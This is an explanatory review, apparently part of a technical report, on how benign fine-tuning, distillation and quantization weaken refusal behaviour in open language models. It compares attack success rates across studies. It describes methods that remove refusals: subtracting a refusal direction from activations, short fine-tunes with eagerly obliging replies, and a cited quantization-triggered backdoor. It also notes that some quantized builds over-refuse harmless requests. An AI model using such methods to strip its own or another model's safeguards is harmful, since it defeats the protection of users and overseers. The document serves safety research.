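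One proposed explanation is that a few unusual examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their training gradients resembled those of harmful data, then trained on the 100 that resembled them least. The original Llama's attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so careful selection reduced the damage, but ordinary examples still caused most of it.

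### The first few words of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, so the opening of a reply constrains the rest. A model rarely gives instructions for making a weapon after writing "I'm sorry", or refuses after writing "Sure, here are the steps". According to one account, known as shallow alignment, refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Some invented numbers show why that would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time. After a refusal it complies anyway in 2% of cases, and after a compliant opening it follows through in 90%. Its ASR is

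$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.064.$$

Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers the first figure to 30% and changes nothing else. The ASR becomes

$$0.30 \times 0.02 + 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.636.$$

Harmless instruction data push in this direction because nearly every answer begins by doing what the user asked.

Qi and colleagues found that training a model to open its replies obligingly can be enough to weaken its safety behaviour. They wrote ten harmless conversations in which the model's replies describe it as an "absolutely obedient agent" or begin a task with an eager promise to comply. After ten passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of harmful requests, compared with 0% before training with the same system prompt. But the examples also gave the model a new identity, so the opening words may not account for the whole effect.

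Guo and colleagues ran the opposite test on models whose safety had held up poorly under fine-tuning, forcing each reply to begin with an apology without changing any weights. For the model trained on 10,000 refusal examples, the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, much as the account predicts. For the model trained on 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The second model still complied after apologising in about a third of cases, so its weakness went beyond the first few words.

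Guo and colleagues also examined where in the network the fine-tuned model goes wrong. They applied the model's output step to the activations of earlier layers to estimate roughly which token the model would predict if it stopped there. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns detection into refusal.

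Two further results are weaker evidence for this view than they look. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so its activations almost completely determine the next token, wherever the damage occurred. The probability of a refusal had also become 11.2 times as sensitive to weight changes in part of the final layer, by a measure based on squared gradients. These gradients grow whenever the model gives the target text a lower probability, so the increase may be a result of losing refusals and not the cause.

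### Refusal as a direction

Much of this research relies on a simple geometric picture. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Researchers record these activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 work introduced the idea, found that this one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To weaken refusals, an engineer can add a negative multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

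$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

Since $v$ is the full difference between the two averages, setting $\alpha$ to −0.2 moves the activations a fifth of the way from the harmful average towards the harmless one. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this at eight layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, and the model's attack success rate rose from 1% to 94% without any training.

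Fine-tuning could weaken safety behaviour either by blurring the model's distinction between harmful and harmless prompts or by leaving that distinction intact but stopping the model from acting on it. Guo and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, as does *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which found that fine-tuned audio models detected harm but no longer refused. Tan and colleagues favour the first. They found that the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together, relative to their spread, in most layers. When they generated text directly from the middle and upper layers, the original model refused nearly all harmful prompts, while the fine-tuned models refused far fewer.

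The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues found the largest changes when they mixed malicious examples into the training data, which the other two studies of harmless fine-tuning did not do. Text generated from a middle layer also depends on the competition between refusing and complying, so fewer refusals there need not mean that the model has stopped recognising harm. The question matters in practice because a model that still recognises harm should be easier to repair.

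### Narrow training with broad effects

Losing refusals changes how a model responds to harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a wider problem, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on ordinary requests largely unrelated to those examples.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that accepts images and was trained on a dataset of faces. Asked a general question about a picture, the model described a skydiving scene that was not there. A judge model gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. Further training on harmless data lowered the score to 55, but the new answer was judgmental and relied on stereotypes. A single example is weak evidence, and the invented scene may reflect damaged image recognition more than bad intent. But the example suggests that later harmless training can hide part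 of an earlier problem without removing it.

A refusal test contains only harmful requests, so it would miss this kind of failure. Finding it requires ordinary prompts and a judge that checks for hostile, deceptive or prejudiced answers.

### Distilling on harmless instructions

Distillation adds the influence of a teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three students that already refused most harmful requests, each with a larger teacher from the same family:

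- Llama 3.2 3B, taught by Llama 3.1 8B
- Gemma 2 2B, taught by Gemma 2 9B
- Qwen2.5 3B, taught by Qwen2.5 7B

The data came from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers, of which 11,435 went into training. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S).$$

Budathoki and colleagues trained all the students with LoRA. They mainly wanted to know whether the format of the training prompts matters. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The team trained one version of each student with the template and one with plain text, then tested both with the template, as users would normally encounter them. For comparison, they also ran SFT on the same data without a teacher.

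The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, and HarmBench has 320 harmful behaviours, each with five test prompts.

| Training | Llama, SORRY | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY | Gemma, HarmBench | Qwen, SORRY | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.72 | 12.18 | 16.04 | 11.56 | 36.29 | 17.69 |
| SFT, plain | 27.12 | 12.19 | 28.71 | 20.37 | 35.15 | 17.75 |
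| SFT, chat | 28.71 | 22.50 | 53.18 | 13.25 | 41.67 | 31.94 |
| Distillation, plain | 27.36 | 29.81 | 19.18 | 14.25 | 34.93 | 17.81 |
| Distillation, chat | 30.86 | 39.75 | 51.36 | 19.56 | 40.99 | 30.81 |

Distillation with the chat template raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every case. The largest increases were 35.3 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and 27.6 points for Llama on HarmBench. With plain text, those increases were 3.1 and 17.6 points. AdvBench and JailbreakBench showed the same pattern at much lower ASRs. For example, Qwen's ASR on JailbreakBench rose from 2.75% to 11% with the template and to 3.25% with plain text.

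In a few cases, plain-text training lowered ASR slightly. Qwen's fell by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench after distillation and by 1.1 after SFT, and Llama's fell by 1.25 on JailbreakBench after distillation. The paper also reports near-zero ASR on AdvBench and JailbreakBench for Llama after SFT, but those values appear to be fractions, while the rest of the table uses percentages. Gemma's 28.71 on SORRY-Bench after plain SFT may also be wrong, because the paper gives the same result as 17.80 elsewhere and 28.71 is also Llama's score for chat SFT.

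Llama's 17.6-point rise with plain text is doubtful too. When Budathoki and colleagues trained on half plain and half chat prompts, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench was 23.06%, lower than the 29.81% for plain text alone, even though adding chat prompts should have raised it. With two other distillation losses, plain-text training left the rate at about 12.5%, almost where it started. The paper reports averages over repeated runs for the other three benchmarks but mentions none for HarmBench. Apart from this result, plain-text distillation did little measurable harm under the chat template.

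Plain-text distillation did weaken safety when the harmful requests were also in plain text. In that format, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 19.92% before training, 40.99% after plain-text distillation and 71.51% after chat distillation. For Qwen, plain-text distillation was worse than chat distillation, at 57.65% against 54.09%. Plain-text training therefore seems to move some of the damage into a format that ordinary users don't see, but anyone who can send the model raw text, as with published weights, can still exploit it.

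#### Separating the two templates

The teacher and the student can receive the same prompt in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues tested all four combinations of teacher and student formats for Llama and Gemma. The table shows the change in attack success rate (ASR) in percentage points.

| Student reads | Teacher reads | Llama, SORRY | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY | Gemma, HarmBench |
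|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +0.64 | +17.63 | +3.14 | +2.69 |
| Plain | Chat | −0.36 | −0.74 | +0.86 | +0.94 |
| Chat | Plain | +1.61 | +1.26 | +2.29 | +1.19 |
| Chat | Chat | +4.14 | +27.57 | +35.32 | +8.00 |

The paper concludes that the student's format is the main driver. The results support a narrower claim, since the chat template did little harm when only the student used it and a great deal when the teacher used it too. The comparison also reports only attack success rate, not how much the students learned. Students whose teacher used a different format may have stayed safer because they learned less overall.

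The students' loss of safety behaviour may have come partly from their teachers, which one table in the paper describes as fine-tuned. If the team first trained the teachers on Dolly in the chat format, they may also have become less likely to refuse harmful requests. That kind of supervised fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%.

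#### Changes inside the students

Budathoki and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each student's refusal direction before and after training. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. After plain-text distillation, it was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three students. After chat distillation, it was 0.53 for Gemma (a rotation of 58 degrees), 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank, by 52% for Gemma, 30% for Qwen and 9% for Llama.

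These changes match the loss of refusals only loosely, since Llama had the smallest changes but the largest increase on HarmBench. The harmless prompts also came from Dolly, the training dataset, so some of the rotation may reflect a change in how the models handle Dolly's instructions, unrelated to refusal.

A small intervention experiment on 40 prompts gives more direct evidence. Adding the original refusal direction back to the plain-text students reduced ASR in all three families, for example from 15% to 5% in Llama. Removing the direction from the chat students raised ASR from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. In Llama, removing it lowered ASR from 35% to 20%, but nine of the 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted those as safe.

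#### The cost in usefulness

Avoiding the chat template loses much of the usefulness that distillation is meant to add. The team measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the length of the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer.

| Student | Before | Plain distillation | Chat distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 19.84 | 24.75 | 29.03 |
| Gemma | 22.35 | 23.63 | 30.18 |
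| Qwen | 22.46 | 23.96 | 28.95 |

Plain-text training kept about half the gain for Llama, but only 16% for Gemma and 23% for Qwen. Mixing the formats did not avoid the trade-off. With half the prompts in each format, Gemma scored 29.60, close to the full gain, but its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.94%.

ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer resembles the reference, and one of the four test sets came from Dolly. On another, Vicuna, all three chat-trained students scored slightly lower than before. The average scores therefore rose partly because the students learned to write like Dolly, so a company may benefit less than it would expect from the averages.

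### Learning refusals from a safer teacher

Dolly has no harmful requests, so it gives a student no practice in refusing. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave students that practice. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and used LoRA to train three open models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher's attack success rate (ASR) on that test was 3.1%.

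| Student | Before | All replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

Training on a safer teacher's replies made none of the students safer. The increases in attack success rate (ASR) for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs, while Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. ASR also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 6.8 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

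Zhang and colleagues suspected that the wording of the replies was the cause. In many of them, o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully or steered its way through an unsafe role-play instead of simply refusing. A judge model classed 33.1% of the replies as such "boundary" cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. When the team trained only on the simple refusals, two of the three students ended up safer than they were before training, as the last column shows. A small student may learn from the boundary cases to engage with harmful requests without learning the judgment that keeps the teacher's answers safe.

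Unsafe answers from the teacher, o1-mini, could also explain some of this result. The team used o1-mini's replies unfiltered, and if o1-mini answered unsafely as often on the training prompts as on the test, the data contained almost 900 unsafe answers. Keeping only simple refusals would have removed those too. This filtering also cut the training set by more than a third, and training on a random sample of the same reduced size would show how much of the improvement came from using less data.

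Some of Qwen's original safety came from its inability to give coherent, relevant answers. Before training, 87% of its replies in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant, which the judge counted as neither safe nor unsafe. Training reduced that share by about ten points and raised the share of unsafe answers by a similar amount, so a model can become more dangerous in a language as it becomes more fluent in it.

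### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher model can also influence a student's behaviour through text unrelated to that behaviour, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. König and colleagues set out to measure how much of a teacher's loss of refusal behaviour carries over to its students.

They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B as teachers and weakened each one's refusals by applying the steering method described above at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. After discarding repetitive or broken answers, they trained a student from the same model family on the rest. They also trained a control student on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table gives ASR on 100 harmful prompts.

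| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To compare the two families, König and colleagues divide the student's increase over the control student by the teacher's increase over the unsteered teacher. For Llama at −0.20 this gives

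$$\tau = \frac{25 - 2}{94 - 1} = 0.25,$$

so a quarter of the damage passed on. For Qwen at −0.25 the ratio is 0.61. Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen students got worse steadily. With only 100 test prompts the estimates are rough, but the main differences are well outside chance: the 95% interval for the Llama student at −0.20 runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, and the control's from 0.6% to 7.0%.

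It is less clear how hidden the signal was. A steered teacher may answer harmless questions in a visibly different way, for example with fewer warnings or a more eager opening, and a student could learn this by ordinary imitation. König and colleagues also did not steer any teachers in a random direction, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the activations in any direction. They limit their claims to teachers and students from the same model family because the earlier work suggests that transfer may fail between very different models.

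### Telling the causes apart

The explanation with the widest support is that models forget safety behaviour when their fine-tuning data lacks safety examples. Budathoki and colleagues' SFT runs used no teacher, yet chat-format training raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench and Qwen's on both benchmarks about as much as distillation did. If missing examples are the cause, adding some should help, and Qi and colleagues found that it partly does. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that imitating a set of refusals can't fully replace the more elaborate training the model first received.

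Forgetting is a poor explanation for the multilingual result, where the training data consisted of replies to harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless consider it the most important cause, partly because their student models also got worse at mathematics. But the students trained on simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability as the others, and two of them became safer, so the mathematical decline and the weaker refusals evidently had different causes.

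Unsafe teacher outputs are a more plausible explanation there, and experiments that deliberately add harmful data show that a small share can weaken safety. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 3.07% of the time after training on clean Alpaca data and 40.38% of the time when 5% of the data was malicious. A teacher that occasionally complies with harmful requests adds similar examples to a student's training set unless someone filters them out.

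The evidence for hidden transfer comes from the control students in König and colleagues' experiment. They had the same prompts and training settings, and also no safety examples, but their ASR rose by only one or two points. Forgetting therefore can't explain why other students reached 33% or 60%. Harmful requests can't explain it either, because the training data contained none.

Each cause needs a different precaution. Including safety examples in the training mix helps prevent forgetting, and filtering the teacher's replies can remove unsafe ones. Neither would necessarily stop a trait that passes from teacher to student through harmless text. The obvious safeguard against that is to test the teacher's refusals before distilling from it. Capital One used a judge model to correct the teacher's replies one by one, but the teacher and student both came from the Llama 3 family, so such a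 trait could still pass through replies that needed no correction.

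## What do quantization and pruning do to safety behaviour?

Researchers have found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can make it refuse far fewer harmful requests, refuse more of them, or change almost nothing. They have nearly always tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changes little. At 4 bits, the outcome depends on the specific combination of model, format and conversion program, and general measures of quality have not predicted it reliably.

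Unlike fine-tuning and distillation, quantization doesn't train the model on new answers, so a team whose quantized model answers as well as the original might assume it is just as safe and skip the safety tests.

### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most combinations used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. In GGUF names such as Q4_K_M, the first number is the approximate number of bits per weight. Eleven other combinations used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Both methods run sample texts through the model to decide how to round its weights. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for those texts before rounding. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence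 and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far.

Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety, including direct harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training). One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by meaning as well as wording.

Kadadekar labelled a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. If quality fell by 2 to 5 points, the build was a "near-hidden danger". Separate labels covered over-refusal, where quality fell and refusals rose by at least 5 points each, and cases where two ways of counting refusals differed by at least 20 points. Nine builds were hidden dangers, and the last one in this table was a near-hidden danger.

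| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
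| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the hidden-danger class. Two more, both builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would catch them. The GGUF builds changed much less, except at 2 or 3 bits. The refusal labels in this table come from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B.

| Format | Builds | In a danger class | Largest change in refusal rate, either direction |
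|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The two tables differ slightly. The first gives a 13.6-point loss for a Q3_K_S build, but by the judge's labels no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. The first table's figures apparently come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The largest losses are large by either method. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and Kadadekar reports that using its labels didn't change the class of any of the ten builds.

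A bigger worry is the 8-point gain in BERTScore for Llama 3.2 1B, since rounding errors shouldn't bring a model's answers that much closer to the reference. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software, which can format prompts differently. A changed chat template alone could lower the refusal rate. Kadadekar kept the decoding settings fixed but reports no test that separates the effects of software and rounding, so some of the 68 points may not come from quantization.

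Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. That sounds like strong evidence that quality and safety are related differently in different models, but pure chance would produce nearly the same result. If each of six models had a positive or negative correlation at random, all six would agree with probability

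$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 0.03,$$

so about 35 of the 36 pairs would split anyway. The ten builds in the first table make the practical case better: a team that checked only quality would have approved them.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. In Kadadekar's dangerous builds the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this into a score that tells a team which builds to send for safety testing. It uses four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, and their average length. The index is a weighted sum,

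$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$ after quantization, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. Features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals get larger weights $w_i$. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, giving a score of 0.43.

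With a cutoff of 0.10, the index put 23 of the 45 quantized builds in a low-risk group that contained none of the ten dangerous ones. Because there were only ten dangerous builds, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate goes down to 72%. Kadadekar also chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Tracking only the proportion of distinct openings would have caught nine of the ten.

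Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the index before using it on other models or software. He presents it as a way to prioritise tests and doesn't suggest that a low score means a build is safe. The study covers English prompts and models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and relies on automated judges. The index also saves less work than it might seem to, because computing it requires the build's answers to harmful requests, and a team that has those answers could count the refusals directly.

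### Shifts in both directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes, and in one model 4-bit quantization made harmful answers less common. The study compared 4-bit versions of three models with their 16-bit originals on the same prompts in two settings. In one, the test supplied the beginning of a compliant reply and the model continued it. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies that complied with the harmful request.

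| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the 6.2-point rise for Qwen2.5 3B and the 10.3-point fall for Llama were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kaya noticed the Llama effect on 200 prompts, registered a prediction, and tested it on 400 new ones. Llama complied with 45.0% of the new prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Of these prompts, 54 got compliance only from the 16-bit version and 13 only from the 4-bit version.

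Llama had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on a set of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so users whose requests only look suspicious would get worse service.

The size of the Qwen2.5 effect is uncertain. These figures come from a judge model, which labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5's replies in this setting as harmful. By human labels, 38.3% were harmful, and the shift was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many replies reached the length limit just after starting to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as harmful. Kaya alone did the human labelling, without seeing which build had written each reply.

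Individual answers were unstable. Even the 8-bit builds, which predicted ordinary text as well as the originals, gave answers that were labelled differently from the originals' answers on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so an engineer can learn little from a handful of changed answers about whether quantization has weakened refusals overall.

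General damage to the models doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured this damage by how much less probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama was the least damaged of the three models, but its behaviour on jailbreaks changed the most. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged Qwen2.5 more than the standard 4-bit format did but did not shift its behaviour.

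### Testing the rounding error itself

Perhaps any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have had the same effect. To find out, Kaya altered the models' weights by the same amount in other patterns. If $W$ is an original weight matrix and $W_4$ its 4-bit version, the rounding error is

$$E = W_4 - W.$$

One control model had every rounding error reversed, so a weight of 0.234 that normally rounds to 0.2 became 0.268. Three others had the errors shuffled among nearby weights, and another three had them replaced with random noise of matching size. All seven used 16-bit numbers, so any change in behaviour had to come from the altered weights, not the storage format. The table gives the change in harmful replies for each model, in the setting where the behaviour of its 4-bit build had shifted.

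| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, reply begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed model differed significantly from the original on its own. If any disturbance to the weights simply made a model more compliant, all of these errors would have shifted compliance in the same direction. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error, and the effect grew roughly in proportion. Half the error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed its predictions of ordinary text.

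A standard approximation for small changes shows why the pattern of the error can matter more than its size. Let $g_j$ measure how strongly the rate of harmful replies responds to weight $j$. If a multiple $a$ of the error is added to the weights, the rate changes by about

$$a \sum_j g_j E_j.$$

The terms of this sum can reinforce or cancel one another depending on the signs of the individual errors, so two sets of errors with the same overall size can have quite different effects. Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum, and if the errors are random, the sum averages zero over many draws.

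The random controls varied widely around their average. For Llama, the six controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real build is 9 points from their mean, which is less than two standard deviations, and the three shuffled controls averaged nearly half the real build's shift. Kaya's results therefore support the claim that the direction of the shift depends on the specific error, but they don't establish that rounding is more harmful than random noise of the same size, which may also move refusals by several points in either direction.

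Because the particular error that quantization introduces matters so much, an attacker can also exploit it. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

Measuring the refusal direction does not show which builds behave differently. In Kadadekar's quantized builds, the direction stayed within about 14 degrees of the original, whether or not the build was dangerous. Kaya found that rounding error moved Qwen2.5's activations towards compliance and Llama's slightly towards refusal, as expected, but activations moved similarly in builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

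### The same format, different results

Kadadekar and Kaya got similar results with llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. By the judge's labels, none of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M builds changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Kaya tried the format on the two models that had shifted under other 4-bit formats, and neither changed significantly. Q4_K_M is larger than those formats, at about 5 bits per weight, but size doesn't fully explain the results, because another format of the same size made Qwen2.5 3B 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful reply. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds on other safety grounds, so using the format doesn't guarantee that a model's safety behaviour is preserved.

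Differences between formats therefore explain part of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The rest is harder to explain because both tested Llama 3.2 3B under AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points in each format, while Kaya found no significant change under AWQ and a 5.2-point drop in compliance under GPTQ. Kadadekar's prompts included direct harmful requests, whereas Kaya used jailbreaks, and the studies used different software to make and run the quantized models. Kaya's GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5 3B failed so badly that Kaya excluded it. The label "4-bit GPTQ" is evidently not enough to predict how a model will behave.

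The 1-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate fell by more than 60 percentage points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. But when Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) converted the same model to another 4-bit format, NF4, in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, its refusal rate on 520 direct harmful requests fell by 0.4 points. Results were mixed for seven other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. SmolLM2 1.7B lost 18.5 points, while three others had no significant change.

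Abbas and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much the measuring method affects such results. Their first phrase detector missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. After they fixed those faults, the detector showed that refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. Two annotators then labelled a sample of 100 responses. Adjusting the results to match their labels reduced the fall to 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. Some of the refusals counted as lost had become confused or irrelevant replies, and others were still refusals in wording the detector didn't recognise.

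According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) also found that quantization had little effect on safety in most models. Sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of generated text, had a larger effect than standard 4-bit quantization.

The safest format varies in larger models too. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on 1,067 questions that a model should usually decline or handle carefully. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

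| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama's 2-bit AQLM build was also safer than its 4-bit QUIP# build, so using fewer bits does not always make a model less safe. The scores come from a judge model that agreed with human experts on 92% of answers. A later version of the audit covers 66 quantized builds, and Kaya reports that it found no method was consistently the safest.

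Kharinaev and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice safety test. One model was a copy of Llama with its refusal direction removed. Human experts rated 37.0% of its open-ended answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original, but both scored 73.9 on the multiple-choice test. A model can evidently pick safe answers from a list and still write unsafe ones, so multiple-choice tests are a poor way to check whether compression has preserved refusals.

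Safety tests run only in English may miss some of the damage from quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found the greatest losses outside English.

### What 8 bits change

The evidence on 8-bit formats is more reassuring. In Kaya's study, no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, and the largest change among Kadadekar's four 8-bit builds was 2.6 points. In Abbas and colleagues' study, one of eight models changed significantly, and it refused more often.

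Capital One and T-Tech both serve their models in FP8, an 8-bit format that none of these studies tested. Capital One's version also rounds activations. Abbas and colleagues found that rounding activations to 8-bit integers can make a model's answer depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. They ran the same 520 harmful requests through SmolLM2 1.7B in two different orders. Only 4% of its replies were identical, and 35 changed between refusal and non-refusal, though the overall refusal rate was almost the same. This happens because grouping requests differently produces tiny numerical differences, which rounding can turn into different words. FP8 might have a similar effect, in which case a single test run would not establish how a model responds to a particular request.

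### Stereotyped answers

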